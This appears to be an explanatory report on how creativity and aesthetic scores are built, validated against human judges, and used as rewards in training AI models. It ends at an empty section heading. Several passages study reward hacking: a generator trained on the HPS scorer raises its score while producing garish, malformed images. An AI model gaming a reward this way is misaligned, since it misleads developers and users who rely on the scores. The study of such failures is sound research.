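# Measuring creativity and aesthetic quality in AI outputs for training and evaluation

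## What is being measured, and how a score becomes a reward

Creativity scores and aesthetic scores are numbers that represent how creative a text is or how good an image looks. AI developers use them to compare models, choose training data and guide training. People produce some of these scores by rating works or choosing between them. But training a model takes far more judgements than a panel of people can give, so developers also build programs that imitate those people's judgements.

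*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows how a score can change a model. The experiment trained a small language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4. From a prompt such as "A snowman standing in the yard", the language model writes a group of alternatives, and the generator draws one image for each. The LAION aesthetic predictor, a program that estimates on a scale from 1 to 10 how much people would like an image, scores each one. The training code subtracts the score of an image drawn from the unedited prompt and raises e (about 2.7) to the power of the difference. An image that scores one point higher than the original therefore earns 2.7 times the reward of an image that scores the same, and an image that scores two points higher earns 7.4 times. A further factor measures how well the image matches the original prompt,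 and a poor match reduces the reward to zero. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward with the group's average and makes the language model more likely to produce the rewrites with above-average rewards.

No person looks at the images during this loop. If the predictor gave higher scores to images with warm light for no good reason, the language model would learn to write prompts that specify warm light.

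### Creativity and beauty

Psychologists usually use Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger's 2012 definition of creativity, which requires both originality and effectiveness. Some write "useful", "valuable" or "fit" instead of "effective", and studies of language models mostly refer to novelty and appropriateness to the task. The effectiveness requirement excludes noise. Kant had already remarked that "there can be original nonsense", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) treats as a forerunner of the definition. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Heinen and Johnson in which people answered a noun with a verb. Random answers got the highest ratings for novelty and the lowest for appropriateness, common answers got the reverse, and creative answers fell in between.

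Whether a text counts as novel or effective depends on the period, the culture and the evaluator's background, as Benedek (2026) points out in *Creativity*. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. Newton's calculus would be creative even if Leibniz had invented it first. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its training data may already contain an idea that seems new to a reader.

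Some philosophers, including Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, would drop the value condition. They hold that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose. The condition is hard to give up when scoring AI outputs, because without it a generator of random words would outscore novelists.

People, processes and products can all be called "creative". Scores for AI outputs judge products, because a reader who marks a story, or a program that marks an image, sees only the finished work. Runco (2025), in *Review of "The Hard Problems of AI"*, objects to inferring creativity from the product alone. He argues that human creativity also requires authenticity (honest self-expression) and intentionality (deliberate choice), and he has added both to an updated definition. In his example, a teacher who marks only the product gives a better grade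 to a student whose polished assignment a chatbot may have written than to one whose rougher work came from the student's own thinking. Product scores cannot settle whether Runco is right about AI, but a developer can still use a good one to identify which of two stories readers will find more original, which is enough for ranking and training.

Aesthetic quality is a different property from creativity. A sunset photograph can please nearly everyone without being original, and some original pictures are ugly on purpose. *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* (Mutter and Hübner, 2024) measured how much the two properties differ. One group of participants composed the most beautiful picture they could from a set of simple shapes, and another group composed the most creative one. Neat rows of shapes made up 52% of the first group's pictures and 26% of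 the second's, while pictures that depicted something made up 4.5% and 29%. Fifty raters then scored the second group's 55 pictures on both qualities. The two sets of ratings correlated at r = 0.55, so they shared about 31% of their variance. But non-experts tended to give low beauty ratings to the pictures that experts rated as creative, with correlations of −0.53 and −0.44 for the two least experienced groups.

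*On the connection between creativity and aesthetics* describes a similar tension among makers and buyers, who tend to treat novelty and aesthetic value as competing and rarely find extreme novelty appealing. A developer who trains a model on how much people like its outputs therefore cannot assume that the model will become more original, and may be discouraging originality. *Position* (2025), a paper on artistic expression, found that image reward models gave lower scores to images that faithfully followed prompts for an unconventional look. In *CREward*, Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) instead built a reward model for creativity itself, with separate scores for an image's geometry, material and texture. Vision-language models supplied the training labels, after a check showed that their judgements tracked human ones.

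### Embeddings, reliability and validity

Programs compare texts and images by way of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a trained network assigns to a word, a text or an image, so that things with a similar meaning or look get similar lists. If each list is an arrow from a common origin, the cosine similarity of two arrows a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

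where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Semantic distance is usually 1 minus the cosine, here 0.04.

The snowman experiment uses this measure to check images against prompts. It embeds both with CLIP, a network that places images and captions in one space, and gives no reward to an image whose cosine with its prompt is 0.2 or below. That threshold is stricter than it may look, because images from the unedited prompts averaged only 0.27. A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing the usual range for its embedding. The choice of embedding also affects the scores. When Nakajima and colleagues scored the same kind of word list with an older and a newer embedding, the results had a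 rank correlation of 0.73, and the older one was more prone to inflate distances between rare words.

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement, with the same judge or another, gives nearly the same result. It is valid if it tracks what its users want to measure. A program that always gives the same story the same score is perfectly reliable, but it may be measuring length. Nakajima and colleagues found a clear failure of validity in the Divergent Association Task, which scores a list of nouns by their average semantic distance. With the newer embedding, none of the model families they tested, of roughly the Gemini 2.0 generation, scored above nouns drawn at random from a lexical database.

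Human judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. In Mutter and Hübner's study, the two least experienced groups agreed more closely about creativity than the experts did (0.57 and 0.75 against 0.49, on a statistic whose maximum is 1). But the experts tended to give higher ratings to pictures by makers with more expertise (a correlation of 0.24), while those two groups tended to give them lower ratings (−0.35 and −0.28). These correlations are weak, and a maker's self-reported expertise is only a stand-in for creativity. Still, choosing judges by agreement alone would have favored the two groups whose ratings fell as the maker's expertise rose.

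### From choices to a reward model

A judge can rate a work on a scale or choose between two works. Ratings are quick, but judges use scales differently. On a scale from 1 to 100, Mutter and Hübner's experts gave a mean creativity rating of 28 and the other groups gave 41 to 44, so a rating of 40 is well above the experts' average but slightly below everyone else's. If a researcher pools such ratings without correction, a picture's mean depends on who rated it. Pairwise choices avoid this problem, since a harsh judge and a generous one can prefer the same picture. But they take more work (55 pictures make 1,485 pairs), and a choice doesn't show whether both works were poor.

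The usual way back from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every work a score s and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction because only differences matter, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

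A reward model replaces the table of scores with a neural network. The network takes a prompt and a work and outputs a score s, so it can score works that nobody has judged. It is trained on pairs in which someone chose one work and rejected the other, and the loss for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen work 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. In the second case, the gradient with respect to the score gap is 2.7 times as large. Over many pairs, the scores come to reflect how often people chose one work over another.

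This procedure assumes that everyone shares the same underlying scores and that their choices differ only by chance. Suppose half the readers love an experimental story and dislike a conventional one, and the other half feel the reverse. The model will give the two stories equal scores, as it would if no reader had a preference.

A reward model also depends heavily on who or what chose the preferred examples in its training data. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for fiction on about 100,000 pairs of stories. In about 6,000 pairs, the preferred story was the one with more readers on a literary website. Another 30,000 paired a human story with a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, for instance by changing the ending. In 10,000 more, language models wrote both stories, and the preferred one came from a model that had access to the human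 author's continuation. In the rest, a little over half by these counts, a language model picked the winner. The reward model identified the preferred story out of four in 75% of test cases, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, the best existing judge tested, and 25% for guessing. That is a real gain, but most of the test labels also began as votes by four language models, which people then checked, so some of the agreement may be between language models.

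### Four uses of a score

The least demanding use of a score is to rank models, because a developer compares averages over many outputs from each model. Chance errors mostly cancel, and so does a bias that affects all the models alike. For example, Xia and colleagues note that reward models can favour longer answers over better ones, but this doesn't affect the ranking if every model writes stories of the same length.

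In filtering, the developer removes works that score below a threshold from a future model's training data. A bias against one kind of work no longer cancels out. The image scorers in *Position* rated historically significant artworks far below AI-generated images, so a strict threshold on such a scorer would remove much of that art.

In best-of-n selection, a model produces n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Xia and colleagues use their reward model this way on stories. Selection favours lucky scoring errors as well as high quality. Suppose that quality and the scorer's error vary independently, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer averages the scores of 500 outputs per model, the error in each average shrinks to about 0.045, so the ranking of models can be right even if single scores are unreliable. If the developer instead draws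 100 answers and keeps the top one, its score will be about 3.5 points above the mean. Half of that gap is error, so the chosen answer is still much better than the average one, but by about 1.8 points rather than 3.5.

Best-of-n can only pick from what the model already produces, but reinforcement learning changes the model. Each step makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the next batch is drawn from the updated model. A kind of image that the scorer overrates can appear once in ten thousand samples at first and become the normal output after enough steps. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a story-writing system whose reward model agrees with human creativity judgements 68% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements are scattered, which would mostly slow training down, or consistent, which would steer the model towards the kind of story the reward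 model wrongly favours.

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a score without improving what the score stands for, or while harming it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro to raise its score on HPS, a model of people's choices between images, which they report correlates strongly with human preference. The HPS score rose, but colours became garish, limbs were duplicated, and measures of how well images matched their prompts fell. They then assembled 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one with visible faults of this sort. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, barely better than chance. A scorer with this blind spot can still rank generators well if none of them produces many such faults, but training a generator to raise the score can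 lead it to produce many.

The snowman experiment is harder to classify. With the larger of the two language models, images from the GRPO-trained rewriter scored slightly lower on PickScore, another preference model, than images from unedited prompts (20.9 against 21.5). But an earlier round of training on curated rewrites may account for the drop, and the comparison used only automatic scores. Output diversity clearly suffered. That rewriter scored 1.01 on a count of effectively distinct rewrites per prompt, where the minimum is 1.

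Such a collapse can happen even when the score is accurate. Shekhawat and colleagues also ran GRPO on a navigation task with an exactly known reward that had four equally high peaks. The trained policy ended at the same peak every time, since visiting the other three would not have raised its average reward. When they divided each reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood was, each peak received between 24% and 26% of the visits. In the image experiment, the same correction raised the number of distinct rewrites only from 1.01 to 1.43.

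## How far human judges agree

Developers test automatic scores of creativity and beauty by comparing them with human judgements. When two people disagree about which of two stories is better, a program cannot match both, so whether a 70% match with human choices is poor or close to the best possible depends on how often people agree with each other. Psychologists studied how consistent such judgements are long before language models existed, and much of their evidence comes from one method.

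### The Consensual Assessment Technique

The psychologist Teresa Amabile published the Consensual Assessment Technique in 1982. She studied how social conditions affect creativity and needed to score single products, such as a poem or a collage, but the tests of the time were designed to detect lasting differences between people. She therefore defined a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. This removes the need for explicit criteria, as Jeffries (2012) points out in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, and the judges may not know why they find one collage more creative than another.

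*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) gives rules for measuring creativity with a panel of judges. The judges work alone, and the researcher neither trains them nor tells them what creativity is. Each judge sees the products in a different random order, since a common order could itself produce agreement. They rate the products against one another, not against the greatest works in the field. If the panel's reliability reaches about 0.70, the researcher averages each product's ratings to get its creativity score. In a typical study, participants get coloured paper, glue and about 15 minutes to make a collage that "makes them feel silly", and about ten artists or art students rate the results.

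Because the technique defines creativity by agreement, Hennessey and colleagues treat reliable ratings as valid ones. But judges could agree because they all reward neat work. Researchers applying the technique to a new task are therefore supposed to also have judges rate technical skill and aesthetic appeal, and to check that judges can separate these from creativity. In the collage studies, creativity ratings closely followed novelty ratings and usually did not correlate significantly with ratings of technical skill.

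Judges have found it harder to agree on graphic design. The pilot studies in *A CAT with Caveats* found reliabilities of only 0.56 for a T-shirt task and 0.69 for a typography task, and technical execution was one suspected cause. Jeffries, Zamenopoulos and Green (2017) then told judges to ignore execution and aesthetic appeal, and reliability was 0.92. The instruction may have helped, but the makers in that study ranged from complete novices to designers with 35 years of experience, and judges agree more easily when the works differ more in quality.

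Information about the maker can also change the ratings. In one of Hennessey's experiments, undergraduates who were told the makers' ages gave a set of collages higher creativity ratings than undergraduates who were not told, even when the ages were false.

Researchers now apply the consensual assessment technique in many different ways. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, found one study that used two judges for 439 engineering designs and another that used 134 judges for two mobile phones. Rating scales ranged from three to ten points. The University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid* reports that Haiying Long, a researcher there, led a review of 84 studies and concluded that the studies' methods don't necessarily establish validity.

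### Alpha, the intraclass correlation and kappa

Most studies that use the technique report Cronbach's alpha. For k judges,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − ΣVᵢ / V)

where Vᵢ is the variance of judge i's ratings across the works and V is the variance of the works' total ratings. If the judges' ratings are unrelated, the variance of the totals is simply the sum of the judges' variances, and alpha is 0. If the judges give high ratings to the same works, the totals spread out further and alpha rises towards 1.

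The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the works. It has as many as ten versions, which differ in whether they describe a single judge or a panel's average, and in whether they count a constant difference in harshness between judges as disagreement. Cseh and Jeffries note that researchers often don't state which version they used, although the choice can change the result a great deal.

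Kappa is for categories, and corrects the rate of exact agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each judge gave their usual mix of answers at random. When judges choose between two works shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.4. A weighted version gives partial credit when two ratings are close but not identical on an ordered scale.

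Suppose one judge rates three stories 1, 2 and 3, and another rates the same stories 3, 4 and 5. Alpha is 1, because the judges order and space the stories identically. The single-judge ICC for absolute agreement is 0.33, since much of the variance comes from the second judge rating every story two points higher. Kappa is −0.13, slightly worse than chance, because the judges never give a story the same rating. Alpha is the most relevant of the three for a reward model trained on choices between works, because a judge's generosity doesn't affect which story they prefer. The ICC matters more for a filter that removes every work below a fixed rating.

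### What pooling does

Alpha describes a panel's average and says little about any two of its members. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two. If the average correlation between two judges is r, the reliability of the average of n judges is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If two judges' ratings correlate at r = 0.30, the average rating of ten judges has a reliability of R = 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. This estimates how well the panel's averages would correlate with those of ten other similar judges. If ratings follow a bell curve, two individual judges would rank a random pair of works in the same order about 60% of the time, and two panels of ten would do so about 80% of the time. A reported reliability of 0.81 may therefore come from judges who individually agree only a little more often than chance.

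Reliability for two levels of agreement between single judges, by size of panel:

| Correlation between two judges | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Because alpha rises with the number of judges, a large panel whose members barely agree can score higher than a small panel whose members agree more. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) gives an example. In the study, 205 college students each wrote a science-fiction haiku in ten minutes, and ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. Alpha was 0.832 for the poets and 0.935 for the students, so the students seemed to agree more closely. When the researchers adjusted both figures to panels of ten, alpha was 0.804 for the poets and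 0.575 for the students. The adjusted figures imply an average correlation of roughly 0.3 between two poets and about 0.12 between two students.

### Experts and lay raters

The poets' average ratings correlated with the students' at only 0.216, and adding more judges would barely raise that. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities estimates what it would be with unlimited judges, which here is 0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935), or about 0.24. The poets and the students were mostly rating different things. A developer who replaced ten poets with a thousand students would get a very reliable measure of what students find creative in a poem, but a poor estimate of what poets do.

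Amabile's early work showed a milder version of this gap. Psychologists, art teachers and artists rated collages by 22 girls aged 7 to 11. Judges within each group agreed enough for the technique, with a reliability of 0.73 for the psychologists and 0.88 for the art teachers. But the artists' ratings correlated at 0.44 with the psychologists' (about 19% shared variance) and at 0.65 with the art teachers'.

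The gap between novice and expert judges depends heavily on the kind of work. Cseh and Jeffries describe a study in which novices' ratings of films correlated very highly with those of critics, though the critics were harsher, and the students who had seen the most films came closest to the critics. Experts and novices agree more about short stories than about poems. In fashion illustration, three novices agreed with one another as well as three experts did. Nearly everyone is familiar with films and stories, which may be why novices' ratings work better for them than for poems.

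People with intermediate experience can sometimes replace experts. Gifted student writers rated stories and poems much as professionals did. A 2013 study by Kaufman, Baer, Cropley and others found that such "quasi-experts" could replace experts in judging short stories but not an engineering design. More expertise isn't always better. When college students each made three sculptures, the makers' and their peers' ratings showed significant differences in creativity between the sculptures, but the ratings of three professional artists did not. Differences between beginners' works may be too small for someone used to professional art to notice.

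Training can bring non-experts' ratings close to those of experts. Dollinger and Shafran showed non-experts 16 drawings with experts' ratings. The non-experts then rated new drawings, and their ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.91 on average. This kind of training is useful for reproducing expert judgement cheaply, but the resulting agreement is not independent evidence that the experts are right, because the non-experts had learned from the experts' ratings.

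Kaufman and colleagues compare the choice of judges to the choice between the Academy Awards, where film professionals vote, and the People's Choice Awards, where the public does. A studio that wants to forecast ticket sales should probably ask the public. A developer whose product writes birthday poems for ordinary users has reason to have them judge the poems, but shouldn't present their scores as a measure of literary originality.

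### The ceiling on prediction

Disagreement between judges limits how well any program can predict one judge's choices. Suppose two randomly chosen judges agree on 70% of pairs, and that every pair is equally contested, with a share p of all judges preferring the more popular work. Two judges agree if both choose the popular work or both choose the other one, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

and p = (1 + √0.4) / 2, or about 0.82. A program that always names the majority's favourite will match a new judge about 82% of the time. Without knowing which judge it is predicting, no program can do better.

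In practice, judges disagree more on some pairs than on others, and this lowers the ceiling on a program's score. If judges are unanimous on 40% of pairs and split evenly on the other 60%, two judges still agree 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). But the perfect program also scores 70%, because it can only guess on the evenly split pairs. When two judges agree 70% of the time, the ceiling can be anywhere between 70% and 82%, and a study has to publish the votes on each pair to show where.

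The ceiling also depends on how the study made its labels. In the equally contested case, a panel of three sides with the wider majority about 91% of the time, so a perfect program would score about 91% against the panel's verdicts. Two programs' scores can differ by nine points just because one dataset used single judges and the other used panels.

Annotators for ImageReward, a 2023 dataset of image preferences, agreed with one another on about 65% of pairs. If all pairs were equally contested, a model could predict one annotator's choices at most about 77% of the time. Later datasets have often reduced the disagreement through selection. For example, the training data for the image scorer HPSv3 excludes contested pairs.

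Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, selected pairs of texts for a test of writing preferences in English and Chinese. They trained 11 annotators for eight hours each, including 50 practice examples and group discussion of disagreements. The annotators scored texts by language models from 0 to 3, and a pair entered the test if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least 1. The first condition only removes pairs in which someone scored both texts equally, because three people who never give a tie always produce a majority, even if they answer at random. The score gap is a stricter test. In the final Chinese set, the median preferred text scored 3 (creative) and the median rejected one scored 1 (formulaic), while in English the medians were 3 and 2. Human readers should find many of the Chinese pairs fairly easy, so the highest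 accuracy a program can reach should be higher in Chinese than in English.

*Beyond Correctness* departs from Amabile's rules by training its judges. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't control its judges at all. It pairs stories from a Reddit forum and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, the votes in a pair had to differ by at least 25%, and the winner had to be the more recent story, so that it hadn't won by being online longer. Pooling so many readers' votes reduces chance error, but Reddit users don't vote independently, and adding more voters doesn't remove influences that act on all of them. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that an author's reputation, social dynamics and the time of posting can all affect the count.

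In a test of a LitBench reward model, 46 crowd-workers compared new stories by language models, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They agreed with the model's preference 56.4% of the time. The reward model may be weak, or readers may have been split on many of the pairs, and that figure alone doesn't show which.

### Noise or taste

Researchers can treat disagreement between judges as noise around a common standard or as a real difference in taste. If it is noise, a judge who prefers the weaker story was tired, hurried or inattentive, and a larger panel gets closer to the right answer. If tastes really differ, a larger panel gives a more precise average, but that average may not match any judge's preferences. Researchers would expect low agreement between individuals and high panel reliability in both cases, so they cannot use alpha to tell which view is correct.

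The AVA dataset shows how large the disagreement can be. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin assembled it in 2012 from about 255,000 photographs on DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter contests and rate the entries from 1 to 10. Each photograph has about 210 ratings on average. The ratings of a typical photograph have a standard deviation of around 1.4, while the standard deviation of mean ratings across photographs is only about 0.7. On these rounded figures, differences between photographs account for about a fifth of the variance in individual ratings (0.49 out of 2.45). By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 210 ratings still has a reliability of about 0.98. An aesthetic predictor trained on AVA averages therefore learns a stable target, but one that predicts any single voter's ratings rather poorly.

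Some of the disagreement among AVA's raters appears to be a matter of taste. The AVA paper reports that photographs with widely spread ratings tended to be edgy or open to interpretation, while those with narrow spreads tended to be conventional in style or subject. Careless rating alone would not obviously produce this difference. Average scores therefore hide the most disagreement when a work is unusual, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reward originality.

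A more direct way to separate taste from noise is to have the same judge rate the same work twice, since taste should mostly persist and noise should change. Suppose ratings from two different judges correlate at 0.30, and one judge's first and second ratings correlate at 0.60. Then 30% of the variance in ratings is common to all judges, another 30% is each judge's stable private taste, and the remaining 40% is noise.

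In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) separated the variance in judgements of facial attractiveness into shared taste, private taste and error. Shared and private taste contributed about equally in three experiments with different faces and raters. He argued that experts had misread high values of Cronbach's alpha when they concluded that people largely share a standard of beauty.

A much larger study by Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and their colleagues had a similar result. They tested the preferences of more than 35,000 people and estimated that an individual's preferences for faces agree with other people's about 50% and disagree about 50%, according to HealthDay's *Science Probes Why Beauty Is In Eye of the Beholder*. They also tested 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of non-identical twins. Smithsonian Magazine's *What's Beautiful?* reports that the split was still about half and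 half among identical twins, who share their genes and usually their family. The researchers had expected a larger genetic effect.

People's tastes probably agree more on faces than on most other kinds of image. Vessel and colleagues (2018) found strong agreement about faces and natural landscapes but much less about artworks and architecture. If this carries over to generated images, an average score will match individual viewers' opinions more closely for a realistic landscape than for an abstract painting.

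If the disagreement is noise, the remedy for a developer is to collect more ratings per work. If it is stable taste, the developer needs to know who gave each rating, and a program that learns each person's preferences can pass the ceiling on a program that gives everyone the same score. In the example with correlations of 0.30 and 0.60, a perfect common score would correlate with one judge's ratings at √0.30, or 0.55, and a perfect personal score at √0.60, or 0.77. Developers can therefore also test whether a disagreement is taste by checking whether personal predictors beat common ones on works left out of training.

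Age, gender and education seem to be poor substitutes for a person's own ratings. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models that accept images, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on predicting particular people's aesthetic judgements. Larger models came closer to human preferences, but including a person's identity in the prompt often made the models' stereotyping worse. The twin results suggest that such profiles would help little even with better models, since identical twins are the same age and usually share an upbringing, yet differ in about half of their taste in faces.

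## Expert readers and rubrics for fiction

Taste in fiction varies partly with readers' training. Since 2023, researchers have asked professional writers and ordinary readers to judge stories by language models, and the two groups have often reached opposite verdicts. Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the prose of current models.

### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

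*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) presents a rubric of 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories. Its four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) come from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use to score people's answers to open problems. To define the headings for fiction, the researchers recruited eight people who teach, study or write it. Each spent 20 minutes proposing up to five measures for each heading, then refined them while reading a very short story from the *New Yorker*.

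The eight participants produced 126 measures, many of them near-duplicates. Three of the researchers sorted these into 14 groups and chose one question to represent each. For example, one participant's remark that originality "suggests that the piece isn't cliche" became a question about whether the story is original and free of clichés. Most groups combined suggestions from several people, but the tests of endings and of emotional balance came from a single lecturer.

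The writing test uses the same headings as the older tests but defines them differently. Fluency in the older tests is the number of meaningful ideas a person produces, while in the writing test it covers matters of craft, such as pacing. Fluency scores from the two kinds of test therefore can't be compared.

The researchers then took 12 *New Yorker* stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, and had GPT-4 reduce each plot to one sentence. Three leading models of 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3) each wrote a story from that sentence. The drafts were too short, so the researchers had each model expand its story, in up to 20 rounds, until it was within 200 words of the original's length.

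Ten new experts judged the 48 stories. Four taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents, and four were writers with a Master of Fine Arts degree (MFA). Three experts judged each set of four stories on the same plot. They read the stories in random order, without authors' names, and gave a yes or no and a written reason for each test. Each set took an expert at least two hours. The experts gave 2,016 answers in total.

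The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers. Its last column is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

| Heading | What the reader decides | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 22 | 33 | 56 | 92 | 0.27 |
| Fluency | Is the pacing balanced? | 8 | 53 | 61 | 94 | 0.39 |
| Fluency | Are scene and summary in balance? | 8 | 50 | 58 | 92 | 0.27 |
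| Fluency | Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 6 | 36 | 14 | 89 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | Does the ending feel earned? | 8 | 19 | 33 | 92 | 0.48 |
| Flexibility | Are inner life and outward action in balance? | 17 | 19 | 36 | 92 | 0.32 |
| Flexibility | Are varied viewpoints convincing, even unlikeable ones? | 8 | 17 | 19 | 72 | 0.44 |
| Flexibility | Are the turns both surprising and fitting? | 11 | 19 | 31 | 89 | 0.39 |
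| Originality | Is the form original? | 3 | 8 | 0 | 64 | 0.41 |
| Originality | Is it free of clichés? | 3 | 44 | 19 | 92 | 0.40 |
| Originality | Would an average reader gain a new idea? | 0 | 19 | 11 | 75 | 0.66 |
| Elaboration | Is the world believable to the senses? | 17 | 42 | 58 | 94 | 0.33 |
| Elaboration | Is every character as complex as the story needs? | 8 | 17 | 17 | 61 | 0.31 |
| Elaboration | Is there meaning below the surface? | 3 | 11 | 6 | 89 | 0.66 |
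| | **Average** | **8.7** | **27.9** | **30.0** | **84.7** | **0.41** |

The magazine stories passed 11.9 of the 14 tests on average, and the models' stories passed between 1.2 and 4.2. All four stories in a set shared a one-sentence plot, yet the experts found a new idea in 75% of readings of the magazine stories and in at most 19% of readings of any model's stories. Most of the originality they noticed must have come from something other than the shared plot.

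Experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with an average kappa of 0.41. They agreed more on how many tests a story passed, and their totals correlated at 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend giving all 14 tests and using the total.

Much of that correlation comes from the gap between the magazine's stories and the models' stories. Suppose the experts had agreed only on the four groups' average totals, and each expert's total for a story varied at random around its group's average with a standard deviation of 2.7 tests. Their totals would still correlate at 0.69. The observed correlation shows that experts can reliably separate published magazine fiction from the model drafts of 2023, but not that they would agree on which of two GPT-4 stories is better. Developers need that kind of judgement to train a model.

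The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. Magazine editors select and revise what they publish, while the models' stories were revised only to make them longer, which may have hurt the pacing. The researchers considered including amateur writers but found it too difficult and expensive, so the results don't show whether a pass rate of 30% is worse than an ordinary person would achieve.

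### What a rubric adds to an overall judgement

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes other ways to collect human judgments of stories, including choices between two stories, rankings, and five-point ratings of qualities such as coherence and surprise. *Art or Artifice?* follows Amabile's consensual assessment technique in relying on experts, but it gave them 14 criteria, so they had less freedom to apply their own idea of creativity.

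The criteria are most useful for diagnosing weaknesses. A developer can learn from a ranking only that GPT-4's stories lost to the magazine's. The table shows that GPT-4's stories came closest on pacing and fell furthest behind on subtext, and the experts' written reasons cite particular sentences and characters.

The rubric added little to deciding which story was best. After finishing the tests, the experts ranked the four stories in each set by preference, and they put the magazine story first 89% of the time. The rankings also showed a clearer difference between GPT-4 and Claude than the test totals did. The two models had almost the same pass rate, but the experts ranked Claude's story second almost twice as often as GPT-4's. The total gives every test the same weight and ignores how well a story passed, so two stories can tie even if readers clearly prefer one.

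A rubric can also penalize stories that break its rules on purpose. Fables often have flat characters, and a monologue may offer a single viewpoint. Even the *New Yorker* stories failed the character test in 39% of readings. The participants refined their measures on a *New Yorker* story, and the professional stories came from the same magazine, so the results don't show how well the rubric works for horror, comedy or romance.

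### What professional editors change

Edits give more precise information than a yes or no because they show which words an expert objects to. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), eight writers first edited 200 AI-written paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense.

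Eighteen writers then edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph of roughly 200 words. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. One model wrote that days in quarantine "stretched like endless corridors", and the editor changed this to say the days blurred together. The faults occurred in similar proportions across the three models, and the writers' quality ratings did not differ significantly between models.

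All the paragraphs in the editing task were written by AI, and a good editor would find things to change in human writing too, so the edit counts alone can't show that the faults are peculiar to AI. Comparing word frequencies with those in the published paragraphs that inspired the writing prompts gives better evidence. Although the models were instructed to avoid clichés, "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of their paragraphs, and phrases such as "a sense of" and "a mix of" were common there but rare or absent in the published ones.

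Editors don't fully agree either. One writer's median rating for the unedited paragraphs was 7 out of 10, and another's was 2. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made about 6. The passages they marked overlapped moderately (0.57, where 1 is complete overlap). All three objected to a simile that compared numbers to an unsolvable riddle, but two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. Edits therefore seem to show where a problem is more reliably than what kind of problem it is.

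The writers ranked paragraphs edited by other writers first, those edited by a language model second, and the originals last. Each edit also gives developers a training pair in which the better text differs from the worse one in a known place.

### Experts and lay readers on the same stories

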